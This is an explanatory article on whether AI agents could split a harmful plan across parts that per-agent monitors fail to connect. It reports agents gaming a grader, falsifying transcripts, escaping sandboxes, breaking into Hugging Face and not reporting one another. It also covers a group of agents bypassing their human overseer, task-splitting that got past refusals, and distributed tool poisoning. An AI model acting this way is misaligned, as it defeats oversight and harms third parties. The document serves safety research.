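# Could misaligned AI instances carry out a plan in parts that no monitor connects?

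## What would it mean for AI instances to spread a plan across parts?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task over many steps with little human supervision. It can write and run code, search the web, edit files and hand parts of the work to other agents. Companies now run agents in groups, often as many copies of one system, and rely on people and other programs to watch for mistakes and misconduct. Most of this monitoring covers one agent at a time. AI safety researchers worry that it could miss harm that several agents cause together, if each agent's part looks harmless and nobody compares their records.

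A firm that sells payroll software might keep its source code in a shared code base, which everyone on the programming team can read and change. The team's manager might then give four AI agents one job each. One builds a screen for holiday requests, one speeds up the monthly reports, one tidies old tests, and the last reviews the others' changes before they go live. This is an ordinary arrangement. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of agents, expects cooperative deployments to become widespread, and its first example is coding agents that build a repository.

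All four agents run on the same model, a trained AI system that a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI produces once and can then run many times. Each running copy is an instance. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance as the software and model in operation, together with their own state, memory and history of interactions. A copy of a working agent is therefore a new instance, and so is any helper that an agent starts. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving every instance a two-part label, with the first part common to all copies of the system and the second unique to one. The payroll agents would share the first part. They began the morning identical, but by noon each has read different files, and none has access to what the others have read unless something passes it on. Copies are also cheap, because developers can spread the high cost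 of training a leading model over millions of instances, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out in its survey of the dangers that arise when AI agents interact.

An instance is an agent if it uses tools, such as a code editor, a browser or a program that runs tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word for an AI that makes plans, adapts over several uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, although Hammond and colleagues concede that the line between an agent and an AI system is not always clear. A transcript is the record of one agent's run. The reports agent's transcript would contain the manager's request, the files the agent opened, each command and its result, and in many cases the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes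 out before it acts or answers. There the agent might note that the report is slow because the program reads the same table twice. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that this text helps with oversight because a model has to work through complex problems in steps, and someone who reads the steps can intervene when they express a worrying intention. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading laboratories, recommends monitoring the chain of thought but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and may prove fragile.

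A monitor is any person or system that reads this material and flags what looks wrong. The manager is a monitor when she skims a transcript, but more and more often the monitor is itself a model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as typical for one advanced agent to review another's actions and reasoning. The purpose is to block an action before it does damage (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies, and developers often build these monitors from their own models (monika_j and Hobbhahn, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, 2026). At the payroll firm, the monitor could well be a fifth copy of the model that wrote the code.

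### Why most monitors read one record at a time

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In practice, that evidence nearly always comes from a single agent. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that, to his knowledge, all current monitoring protocols are applied to the transcripts of individual agents. This is per-agent monitoring, which includes monitors that judge each step or message separately.

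The most obvious reason to monitor transcripts one at a time is their volume. After agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one). METR gave much of the reading to AI agents and still spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. Joint monitoring, which judges the records of several agents together, is harder still, because the important evidence may lie in how the records relate to each other. There are about 844,000 possible pairs among 1,300 transcripts. Reading every pair would be impractical, so someone has to decide which transcripts belong together, a decision that isn't needed when each transcript is monitored separately.

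Everyday monitoring is more limited. According to figures from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as given by the blog ai.rud.is (2026), automated monitors read everything in one class of traffic and as little as 0.02% in another, and a second stage then passes about 50 transcripts a week to human researchers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Wider coverage helps with any fault that is visible in one transcript, but it does not by itself ensure that the same reader sees both transcripts when a plan is split between two. A monitor that has to stop an action must also decide before the action happens, when the transcript showing the rest of the plan may not exist yet.

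Organisations also divide monitoring among teams. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups of 15, for general support, technical problems and accounts. A separate team monitors each group and forms its own view of normal behaviour, and nobody correlates the teams' findings. A pattern across all 45 agents can then look normal to each team. A February 2026 risk report from Anthropic likewise lists monitoring of its coding agent, monitoring of proposed code changes and security monitoring under separate headings, though the people involved may still share what they find.

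Privacy is the obstacle to connecting transcripts across customers. Suppose the payroll firm and one of its clients both rent agents from the same provider. Each would have good reason to object if the provider read its transcripts alongside the other's. If they use different providers, no single party holds both sets of transcripts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally merges the transcripts of several agents into one chronological record, but only on the assumption that one deployer controls all the agents.

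### Misalignment and collusion

An agent is misaligned when it pursues an aim that its developer or user did not intend and would not accept. If the reports agent miscalculates overtime, it has made a mistake, but if it rewrites a test so that the wrong total passes, because its training rewarded passing tests, it is pursuing an aim the manager did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats misalignment as one of the factors that make AI systems more likely to end up outside anyone's control. Anderson argues that agents can be dangerous even when they adopt an unwanted goal only in a particular setting. Even if each agent is aligned, the group may not be, as Bariach and Law (2026) write in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*.

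Collusion is harder to define. In economics and law, the word generally means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, as when firms fix prices. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) keeps both conditions but allows collusion to be tacit, arising from shared incentives without direct communication. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) does not require the agents to profit, partly because it is hard to say what the agents in the Hugging Face incident gained for themselves. It does require them to communicate, explicitly or implicitly. Hammond and colleagues define collusion most broadly, as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They doubt that one can ascribe intent to simpler systems at all, and they include agents that never had competing interests. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) follows their definition.

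collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which reports on another group of agents at work on a public wiki, defines collusion more practically, as agents working together to get ahead on a task by means their developers never intended. We can broaden this slightly and define collusion as cooperation between agents, against the wishes of the people responsible for them, to gain something those people did not mean them to have. Under this definition, agents can collude without secrecy and without sending each other messages. The definition does depend on what the people in charge want. The payroll manager wants her four agents to cooperate, so evidence that they cooperate does not show that they are colluding.

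### Four cases that look alike

Suppose a month's changes to the payroll code together expose employees' bank details, though no single change would have. The exposure could have quite different explanations.

Agents with no bad aim of their own could still carry out a human's harmful plan in parts. An outsider who wants the data can break the job into requests that each sound like routine work and give them to different agents. Anderson cites a cyber-espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Anthropic's model Claude to split tasks into benign-looking pieces for other Claude agents. An attacker can also use tool poisoning, the planting of harmful instructions in a tool that agents use, and divide the instructions among several tools.

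Misbehaviour can also spread from one agent to another. The agent that tidies tests might find that its job goes faster with a security check switched off, and leave a note in the code base recommending this. The next agent might then read the note and do the same. Anderson reports that in the Hugging Face incident, one agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. This kind of spread requires no plan. The misbehaviour will often be visible in each agent's transcript, so per-agent monitoring has a fair chance of catching it, though it may miss how fast the misbehaviour is spreading.

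The agents could also agree on a plan by leaving one another messages about who does what, and then carry it out. The messages may be open, or they may be hidden inside something that looks ordinary, a practice called steganography. Either way, the plan leaves traces that a monitor can find if it looks in the right place and can read them.

A common plan without communication is the hardest case to picture. Copies of one model in similar situations might separately arrive at the same aim and the same view of which part falls to which job. Hammond and colleagues note that two systems' choices cannot become correlated without some transfer of information, but that the transfer may come from a common cause rather than a message. Shared training could be such a cause. They add that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for working together. Several instances can also go wrong together because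 they share training, inputs or surroundings, but a common plan needs parts that fit each other. If all four payroll agents choose the same weak password, for example, that is a correlated failure and not a plan.

| Case | Where the harmful purpose lies | What passes between the agents | What one transcript may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider divides the task | With a person | Ordinary work, or nothing | A reasonable request, properly done |
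| Misbehaviour spreads | In one agent at first, or in something it read | Notes, files, examples | The misbehaviour itself |
| Agents communicate and agree | With the agents | Messages, open or hidden | One side of the exchange |
| Agents act on a common plan in silence | With each agent separately | Nothing about the plan | One part, perhaps with the reasoning for it |

The last row counts as collusion under Hammond and colleagues' definition, but not under definitions that require communication. The table's categories can also overlap. A shared code base is both a workplace and a communication channel, since other agents may read any change an agent makes. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion to break down for agents whose ways of communicating may differ greatly from human ones.

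### Three conditions

The full worry is that misaligned instances carry out a plan in parts that no monitor connects. This worry applies to the last two rows of the table, and the scenario requires three conditions to hold at once.

To spread a plan across parts, AI instances must share a goal that the people responsible for them would reject. Agents with unrelated faults may cause damage, but they aren't carrying out a plan. The instances must also be able to coordinate by sending messages, leaving traces in shared files, or being similar enough that each does what the others' parts require. Otherwise, even instances with the same goal will duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

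Finally, the monitoring must fail to connect the parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* states this condition precisely for a task that an orchestrating agent divides among other agents: no single agent's transcript entails the harm, but the union of all the transcripts does. The same would be true if the agents had divided the work among themselves. A monitor that sees only one transcript lacks the information to find the harm, and one that sees them all could still overlook it.

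The evidence differs for each condition. Most of the monitoring that companies describe publicly is per-agent. On coordination, records from the 2026 incidents show agents passing information to one another without permission. The records from the Hugging Face case don't show agents evading a working monitor, because, as Anderson notes, OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems for those evaluations. The evidence is weakest for a common goal. The agents in that incident sought only the answers to their own test, which is very different from a goal that copies of a model would carry from one job to the next. Evidence for one condition in one setting also doesn't establish whether all three would ever hold at once. The whole worry assumes that harm can be divided into pieces, none of which looks harmful.

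## Why can steps that each look harmless add up to harm?

Much of the evidence comes from the tools that agents use. Before the payroll firm's reports agent does any work, its software loads a list of available tools into the model's context, the text the model uses to decide what to do next. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. One tool might read the salary table and another might send emails. In *MCP-DPT*, a survey of defences, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) point out that these descriptions influence an agent's decisions before any tool has run.

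Many tools come from outside parties that neither the user nor the developer knows. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers one or more of these tools. Anyone who controls a server can poison its tools through their descriptions or their output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that users may not notice because they often see only part of what the model reads. A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, so the paper recommends requiring fresh approval for any change.

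A poisoned tool description can do damage even if the agent never uses that tool. The agent reads all the descriptions when it plans, so text attached to a weather tool can affect how it uses an email tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing defences against such attacks on 97 banking, travel and office tasks. The defences helped, but the attacks still succeeded fairly often. The agents also completed most of the users' real tasks, so a user would have had little reason for suspicion. The test was harsh, since the researchers poisoned about 40% of the tools in each group.

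Scanning every tool description before the agent reads it produces both false alarms and misses, as Shi and colleagues explain. Many honest descriptions refer to other tools. For example, the description of a bank-transfer tool might include an instruction to confirm the user's identity first. A description can also influence the use of another tool without mentioning it. Whether a description is suspicious depends on the task and the other tools, and a scanner that reads one description at a time has no information about either. Their defence therefore works during the task. If a planned step doesn't fit the user's request, or relies on details that came from neither the user nor earlier results, the system isolates the tool involved and plans again. In their tests, this reduced successful attacks to a negligible level and used about 50% more tokens.

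In 2026 the ASSET Research Group showed that harmful content can be split so that no single piece contains all of it, a technique called distributed tool poisoning (The Hacker News, 2026). A scanner that looks for a complete harmful instruction in one place may find nothing.

### Ordinary tools that are dangerous together

Tools can also be dangerous in combination even when nobody has planted anything in them. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, scanned 10,121 MCP servers that offered 90,200 tools in total. They assumed the servers were not malicious and looked for ways an outsider with ordinary access could combine the tools to do damage. Their program first works out what each tool takes in and what it can affect. It then uses a language model to check, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the output or side effect of the first could feed into the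 second. The program keeps chains of up to four tools that begin with outside input and end in a sensitive operation, such as a network request.

The researchers checked by hand every report from a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language. Twenty reports described a chain of tools, and the researchers reproduced the harmful effect for 19 of them on an isolated test machine. These 19 chains came from nine servers. When the researchers ran only the last tool in each of these chains, with the same starting state and privileges, the effect never occurred. This is good evidence that the harm depended on the combination of tools and not on the last tool alone.

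In one confirmed case, a server for controlling a web browser offered tools for opening pages, clicking and uploading files. Each tool did what a browser normally does, but together they could send a private file to a stranger's website. The maintainers of a widely used server first said the problem fell outside their security policy, but about two weeks later they changed how the upload tool handled files.

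Three scanners that examine tools one at a time reported no chains on the same 100 servers. Those scanners might just be weaker, but Zha and colleagues also switched off only the part of their own program that relates tools to each other. The program still found all 105 single-tool flaws they had confirmed, but none of the chains. A language model that read each server's code without the rest of the program found six of the 19 chains.

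Nine servers in 100 is a minimum for the sample, because nobody knows how many chains the program missed. The figure of 8,422 reported chains for the whole collection is much weaker evidence, because the researchers confirmed only a small sample of them. That sample included no chains from servers with 50 or more tools, which produced about 31% of the total. The researchers also left out chains that run across several servers, although one agent can use more than one server. Checking combinations of tools within a single server is affordable. Most servers have fewer than ten tools, which makes at most 72 ordered pairs. At the study's prices, checking the 462 pairs on a server with 22 tools would cost about 19 cents.

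### What a check of single parts cannot know

Let p₁ to pₖ be the parts of a job. A monitor applies a rule m to one part at a time, where m(p) = 1 means that it flags the part and m(p) = 0 means that it lets the part pass. Suppose again that the parts together cause a harm that none of them causes alone, and that each part also appears in honest jobs, where it does no damage. Because m depends only on the part, m(pᵢ) has the same value in an honest job as in the harmful one. A monitor that never flags honest work will therefore pass every part of the harmful job.

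At the payroll firm, one agent might back up the staff records, including bank details, to a locked archive folder. Another might unlock the folder so that contractors can read some old manuals. Each step is sensible on its own, so a monitor that reads only one of the two transcripts could be right to approve it. Together, the steps would give the contractors access to every employee's bank details.

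*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) compares several kinds of monitor on the same divided material. A stronger classifier for the single parts did not help, and detection recovered only when the monitor could observe different information. Seeing the whole record wasn't always enough, because the monitor also had to put the pieces into a form that revealed the harm.

Banks have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem. In the United States, a bank must report cash deposits of more than $10,000. Three deposits of $4,000 add up to $12,000, but each is below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to $3,000 would catch them, but it would also produce many reports of shops depositing their takings. The rules instead require the bank to add up a person's cash deposits over a day, which works only if the bank knows that the same person is behind all three. An agent monitor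 has a harder task because there is no common unit for adding up actions such as making a backup and changing folder permissions.

### Why division does not always help

The mathematical argument assumes that each part looks exactly as it would in honest work. In practice, parts often differ from honest work in ways a monitor could notice, and a plan with more parts gives the monitor more chances to notice. Suppose a plan has 20 parts and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of flagging each one. The chance that it flags none is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that it flags at least one is about 64%. If the same monitor would have had a 64% chance of catching the undivided job, dividing it gains nothing. Division helps a plan escape detection only if it weakens the signal in each part enough to offset the monitor's extra chances.

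The 64% chance of an alarm is useful only if the monitor rarely flags honest work. If it also flags 5% of honest parts, it will raise at least one alarm on 64% of honest jobs with 20 parts, so an alarm won't help the manager tell harmful jobs from honest ones. If it flags only one honest part in a thousand, the figure for honest jobs drops to about 2%, and an alarm deserves attention. The 64% also assumes that the checks are independent. A monitor that misses one part because of a general blind spot will probably miss similar parts too, so the 20 checks may be only as effective as far fewer independent ones. An alarm about one part leads to the rest only if somebody investigates, or if a system combines weak signals from many agents.

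In *Multi-Agent AI Control* (UK AISI, July 2026), Makins, Angelini and colleagues found that when more agents coordinate on an attack, monitoring each agent separately is less likely to catch any of them. More attackers meant more chances to detect one, but in their tests this did not make up for the lower chance of catching each attacker.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hacking group, GTG-1002, divided its work among Claude agents. According to Anderson, this got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. A refusal checks only one part of the work, because each agent can judge only the request it receives. An agent that would refuse to help with a break-in may have no reason to refuse an ordinary-looking technical task that is part of one.

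Some of Anthropic's newer safeguards try to block every query in the highest-risk subject areas. Because they block by subject, they don't need to detect the overall plan. Anderson cautions that divided tasks may still get through in other subject areas. Models that anyone can download are more exposed because they rely on refusals for protection.

### Monitors that follow a whole sequence

A monitor that considers earlier steps has a better chance of detecting what they add up to. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests this on 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, each divided into a series of requests to a single agent. The harmful tasks have three to 13 requests, with a median of seven. A language model wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tools. The researchers measured how many harmful conversations each monitor caught when it was allowed to raise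 false alarms on at most 10% of the harmless ones.

The researchers also measured timing. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm comes between when the agent first commits to something harmful and when it completes the harmful goal. The table gives results for four monitors built on the same model. A monitor's alarm threshold can differ between the two columns because they chose the best permitted setting for each measure.

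| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations caught | First alarm at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, alone | 78% | 33% |
| What all the requests so far amount to | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, with the conversation so far as background | 94% | 43% |
| Key quotations that another step picks out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Following the sequence clearly helps, but a monitor with no memory still caught 78% of the harmful tasks, so dividing the tasks had not made every part look harmless. In many conversations the agent did something openly harmful well before the request meant to complete the plan.

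Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early. An early alarm can still prevent the harm, but it stops users' work before they have done anything wrong. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge actions also wrongly flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. All the conversations were synthetic, and the paper warns that good scores don't show whether a monitor would catch an adversary who is trying to avoid it.

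A sequence monitor's success also depends on what it looks for. In another part of the benchmark, the user's requests are innocent and a tool's output contains the harmful instruction. There, the monitor that judged what the requests amounted to did little better than chance at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, while the monitor that judged the agent's actions told them apart almost perfectly. The paper also cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several changes to a code base. Monitors that simply received more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

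A tool may also behave well for several uses and do harm later. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a defence for cases where each message may look harmless on its own. It considers both the tool's behaviour so far and the exact action the agent is about to take. They scored the defence by starting at 100 and subtracting two points for every 1% of malicious actions it allowed and 1.5 points for every 1% of normal actions it blocked. The best version scored 84.2 on cases like those in its training and 56.9 on unfamiliar ones. A defence that learns to recognise dangerous combinations may therefore do much worse on new kinds.

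All these monitors judge steps from one agent's record, which links the steps the way a customer's name links deposits at a bank. A monitor of several agents would lack this advantage.

### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show mathematically in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that making each agent safe may not be enough to avoid the problem. They study corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

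The analysis begins with a single agent that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how much good or harm its action would do. Waiting gives the person a chance to stop a harmful action, but people sometimes choose badly. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person's choices are. The agent then prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. It is therefore more willing to wait when it is more uncertain or the person is more reliable.

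The paper's main example has two agents, each with one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign, ask the manager or scrap the campaign. Each expects a value of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so either agent would ask the manager if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The first agent then expects these values:

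| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap the campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Asking the manager is the first agent's best choice only if the second agent scraps its campaign. Otherwise the manager might run only the second campaign, and the first agent expects that to lose money. The first agent can prevent this by launching its own campaign. The second agent's best reply is to launch too, and neither can then do better by changing only its own choice. Each agent would have deferred to the manager if it were the only one, but with two agents, both bypass her.

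If the other agent is going to act, an agent's decision depends on how much its own action changes the total value. For the first agent, this difference has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean is now well above the limit for waiting, which is half the variance, or 0.16. If the values of the two actions simply add up, each agent makes the same difference whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the group is then corrigible if each agent is, and the argument extends to any number of agents. A small departure from simple addition can break this result. With a limit of 0.5, an agent with an estimate of 0.4 would wait on its own, but a bonus of 0.15 for joint action raises its estimate to 0.55.

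In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries with automated cyber-defence systems. Each system would wait for approval if it were alone, but prefers to act at once if it expects the other to. The two systems do best if both wait. But if both act, neither would gain by being the only one to wait, so the worse outcome can also persist.

These results are proofs about idealised agents, not measurements of language models. The main ones concern two agents that choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and do not revise their beliefs. Communication might help such agents agree to wait, or it might make the problem worse. Still, the advertising agents have no hidden aim or plan, and each would pass a corrigibility test on its own, so a developer who tests agents only one at a time could not rule out this kind of failure.

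### Where the comparison with poisoned tools fails

Distributed tool poisoning shows that parts that each look harmless can be harmful together. But it is a poor model of collusion between AI instances, because an outside author has already done the hardest work by choosing the aim and writing pieces that fit together. A single agent then reads all the pieces in one context, where the model can combine them as it would any other related text.

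The payroll agents would have no such author, so they would have to come up with a common aim themselves and divide the work into parts that fit together. A mistake by one agent could ruin the plan or expose it.

Something would also have to bring the parts together. One agent could collect them, but then its transcript would show much of the plan. A shared code base could combine them without a collector, because changes to software take effect together even if no agent has read them all. The poisoned-tool comparison may therefore understate how hard collusion would be to detect. When an agent acts on poisoned tools, the harmful action appears in its transcript, where a per-agent monitor has a fair chance of detecting it. Instances that worked through shared files might leave no single transcript containing the whole harmful action.

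The espionage campaign is closer to collusion than the poisoned tools are, because Claude agents divided up the work and carried it out. But people supplied the aim, so the agents didn't need to agree on one.

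## Have AI instances already coordinated without permission?

AI instances have coordinated without permission, at least while developers were training and testing them. In the best-documented case, hundreds of agents at OpenAI adopted a shared goal that nobody had given them, divided the work and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical account of the whole episode the following month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research and released that same month, focuses on what the agents did and why.

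### Notes on a shared server

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, environments that limit what each agent can reach. Many of the sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages. On May 12, during training, an agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for fetching packages, so they could leave notes without breaking into anything.

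By May 26, agents were using a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, helped partly by information from the notes. On June 26, agents taking a cybersecurity test gave themselves administrator rights over the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and to an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

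The agents' heavy traffic knocked out the server late on July 4. Responders then discovered the administrator access, took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

### About 1,200 agents find one another

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't offer a way in. The developers didn't intend this, but it isn't always easy to tell in advance whether a flaw can be used to break in.

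OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for several days. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of one research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had seen signs of other agents on the rebuilt server and realised that it could still leave messages there, so it posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." By July 13, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

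Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. METR believes that they would have earned a perfect score by submitting these flags. But the agents had inferred from the ExploitGym research paper that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag without breaking in. They spent most of the next few days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI was not running.

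### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder. The newcomer had a much larger budget, so the founder handed over its notes and unfinished research. The newcomer soon became the main coordinator. It assigned other agents to three approaches: replacing the program under attack with an easier one, falsifying transcripts, and interfering with the grading. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

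The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a file, veto a plan or ask others to hold off. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a spare copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded the copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

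The coordination didn't always go well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally posted under another's name. Some then began to sign important messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to volunteer. Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and expected the grader to fail them for it. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, but the others urged it on. The hesitant agent wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."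 Another agent tried something that could permanently crash it and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Unlike a lone agent, a group can learn from an experiment that ends the run of the agent conducting it. However, the agents never found a general way past the grader in the period METR studied, and METR finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

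### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the grader worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had exposed on the public internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server release private data. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines and became one of the attack's coordinators.

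About 700 agents took part in the attack, and hundreds of them dropped their other work to join. They included over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process its users' data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR used AI to classify the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the results closely.

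| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To get the program under attack reset | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

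OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. In METR's analysis, that was the main motive for at most about 30% of these agents, while around 60% mainly wanted to understand the grader. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

Many agents also recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, saying this would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

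The attack faded early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced on July 16 that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's servers, where agents in later runs had again gained high-level access. OpenAI's responders investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced some of those credentials after the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21.

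### How the case compares with the three conditions

The agents certainly coordinated, since they had a channel, assignments and agreed rules. Because they used these to cheat, the case also counts as collusion. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model with similar tasks, which may have helped them coordinate. It may also explain why METR often saw them understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own.

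The agents also had a common goal, and some gave up their own chances for it. But the goal came from their situation, since each had to satisfy the same grader and most faced a task that seemed impossible. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the same habits. Neither report shows agents pursuing the goal in unrelated work, although METR's investigation did not cover how far they might have gone in other circumstances.

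On July 19, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Agents can help later runs this way without running at the same time or exchanging messages about a plan.

The case least fits the condition about monitoring, because the harm was plain in individual transcripts. Agents wrote openly about cheating, break-ins and stolen credentials. OpenAI later tested its review model, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect, on a set of runs from the incident. In these preliminary tests, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

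OpenAI made both claims in hindsight, and METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. The claims are still plausible, given how explicit the agents were. Monitoring each agent separately would probably have caught this plan if OpenAI had been using it. But OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on agents that wrote code for its staff.

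### What the agents tried to hide

The agents worked hard to deceive the automated grader. METR found falsified tool calls in 96 of the transcripts it reviewed, or about 7%. In a falsified call, the result in the transcript did not come from the command the agent appeared to run. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test. More careful falsification would be harder to spot, so METR can't rule out that it missed some. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

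They showed no similar interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read their plans there. They often looked for ways around automated security checks, but very rarely wrote about hiding from people. The clearest exceptions concerned Hugging Face. For example, one agent submitted a malicious code change and described it as routine diagnostics.

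The agents didn't report each other either. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, and none of them went through with it. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, while others saw no easy way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

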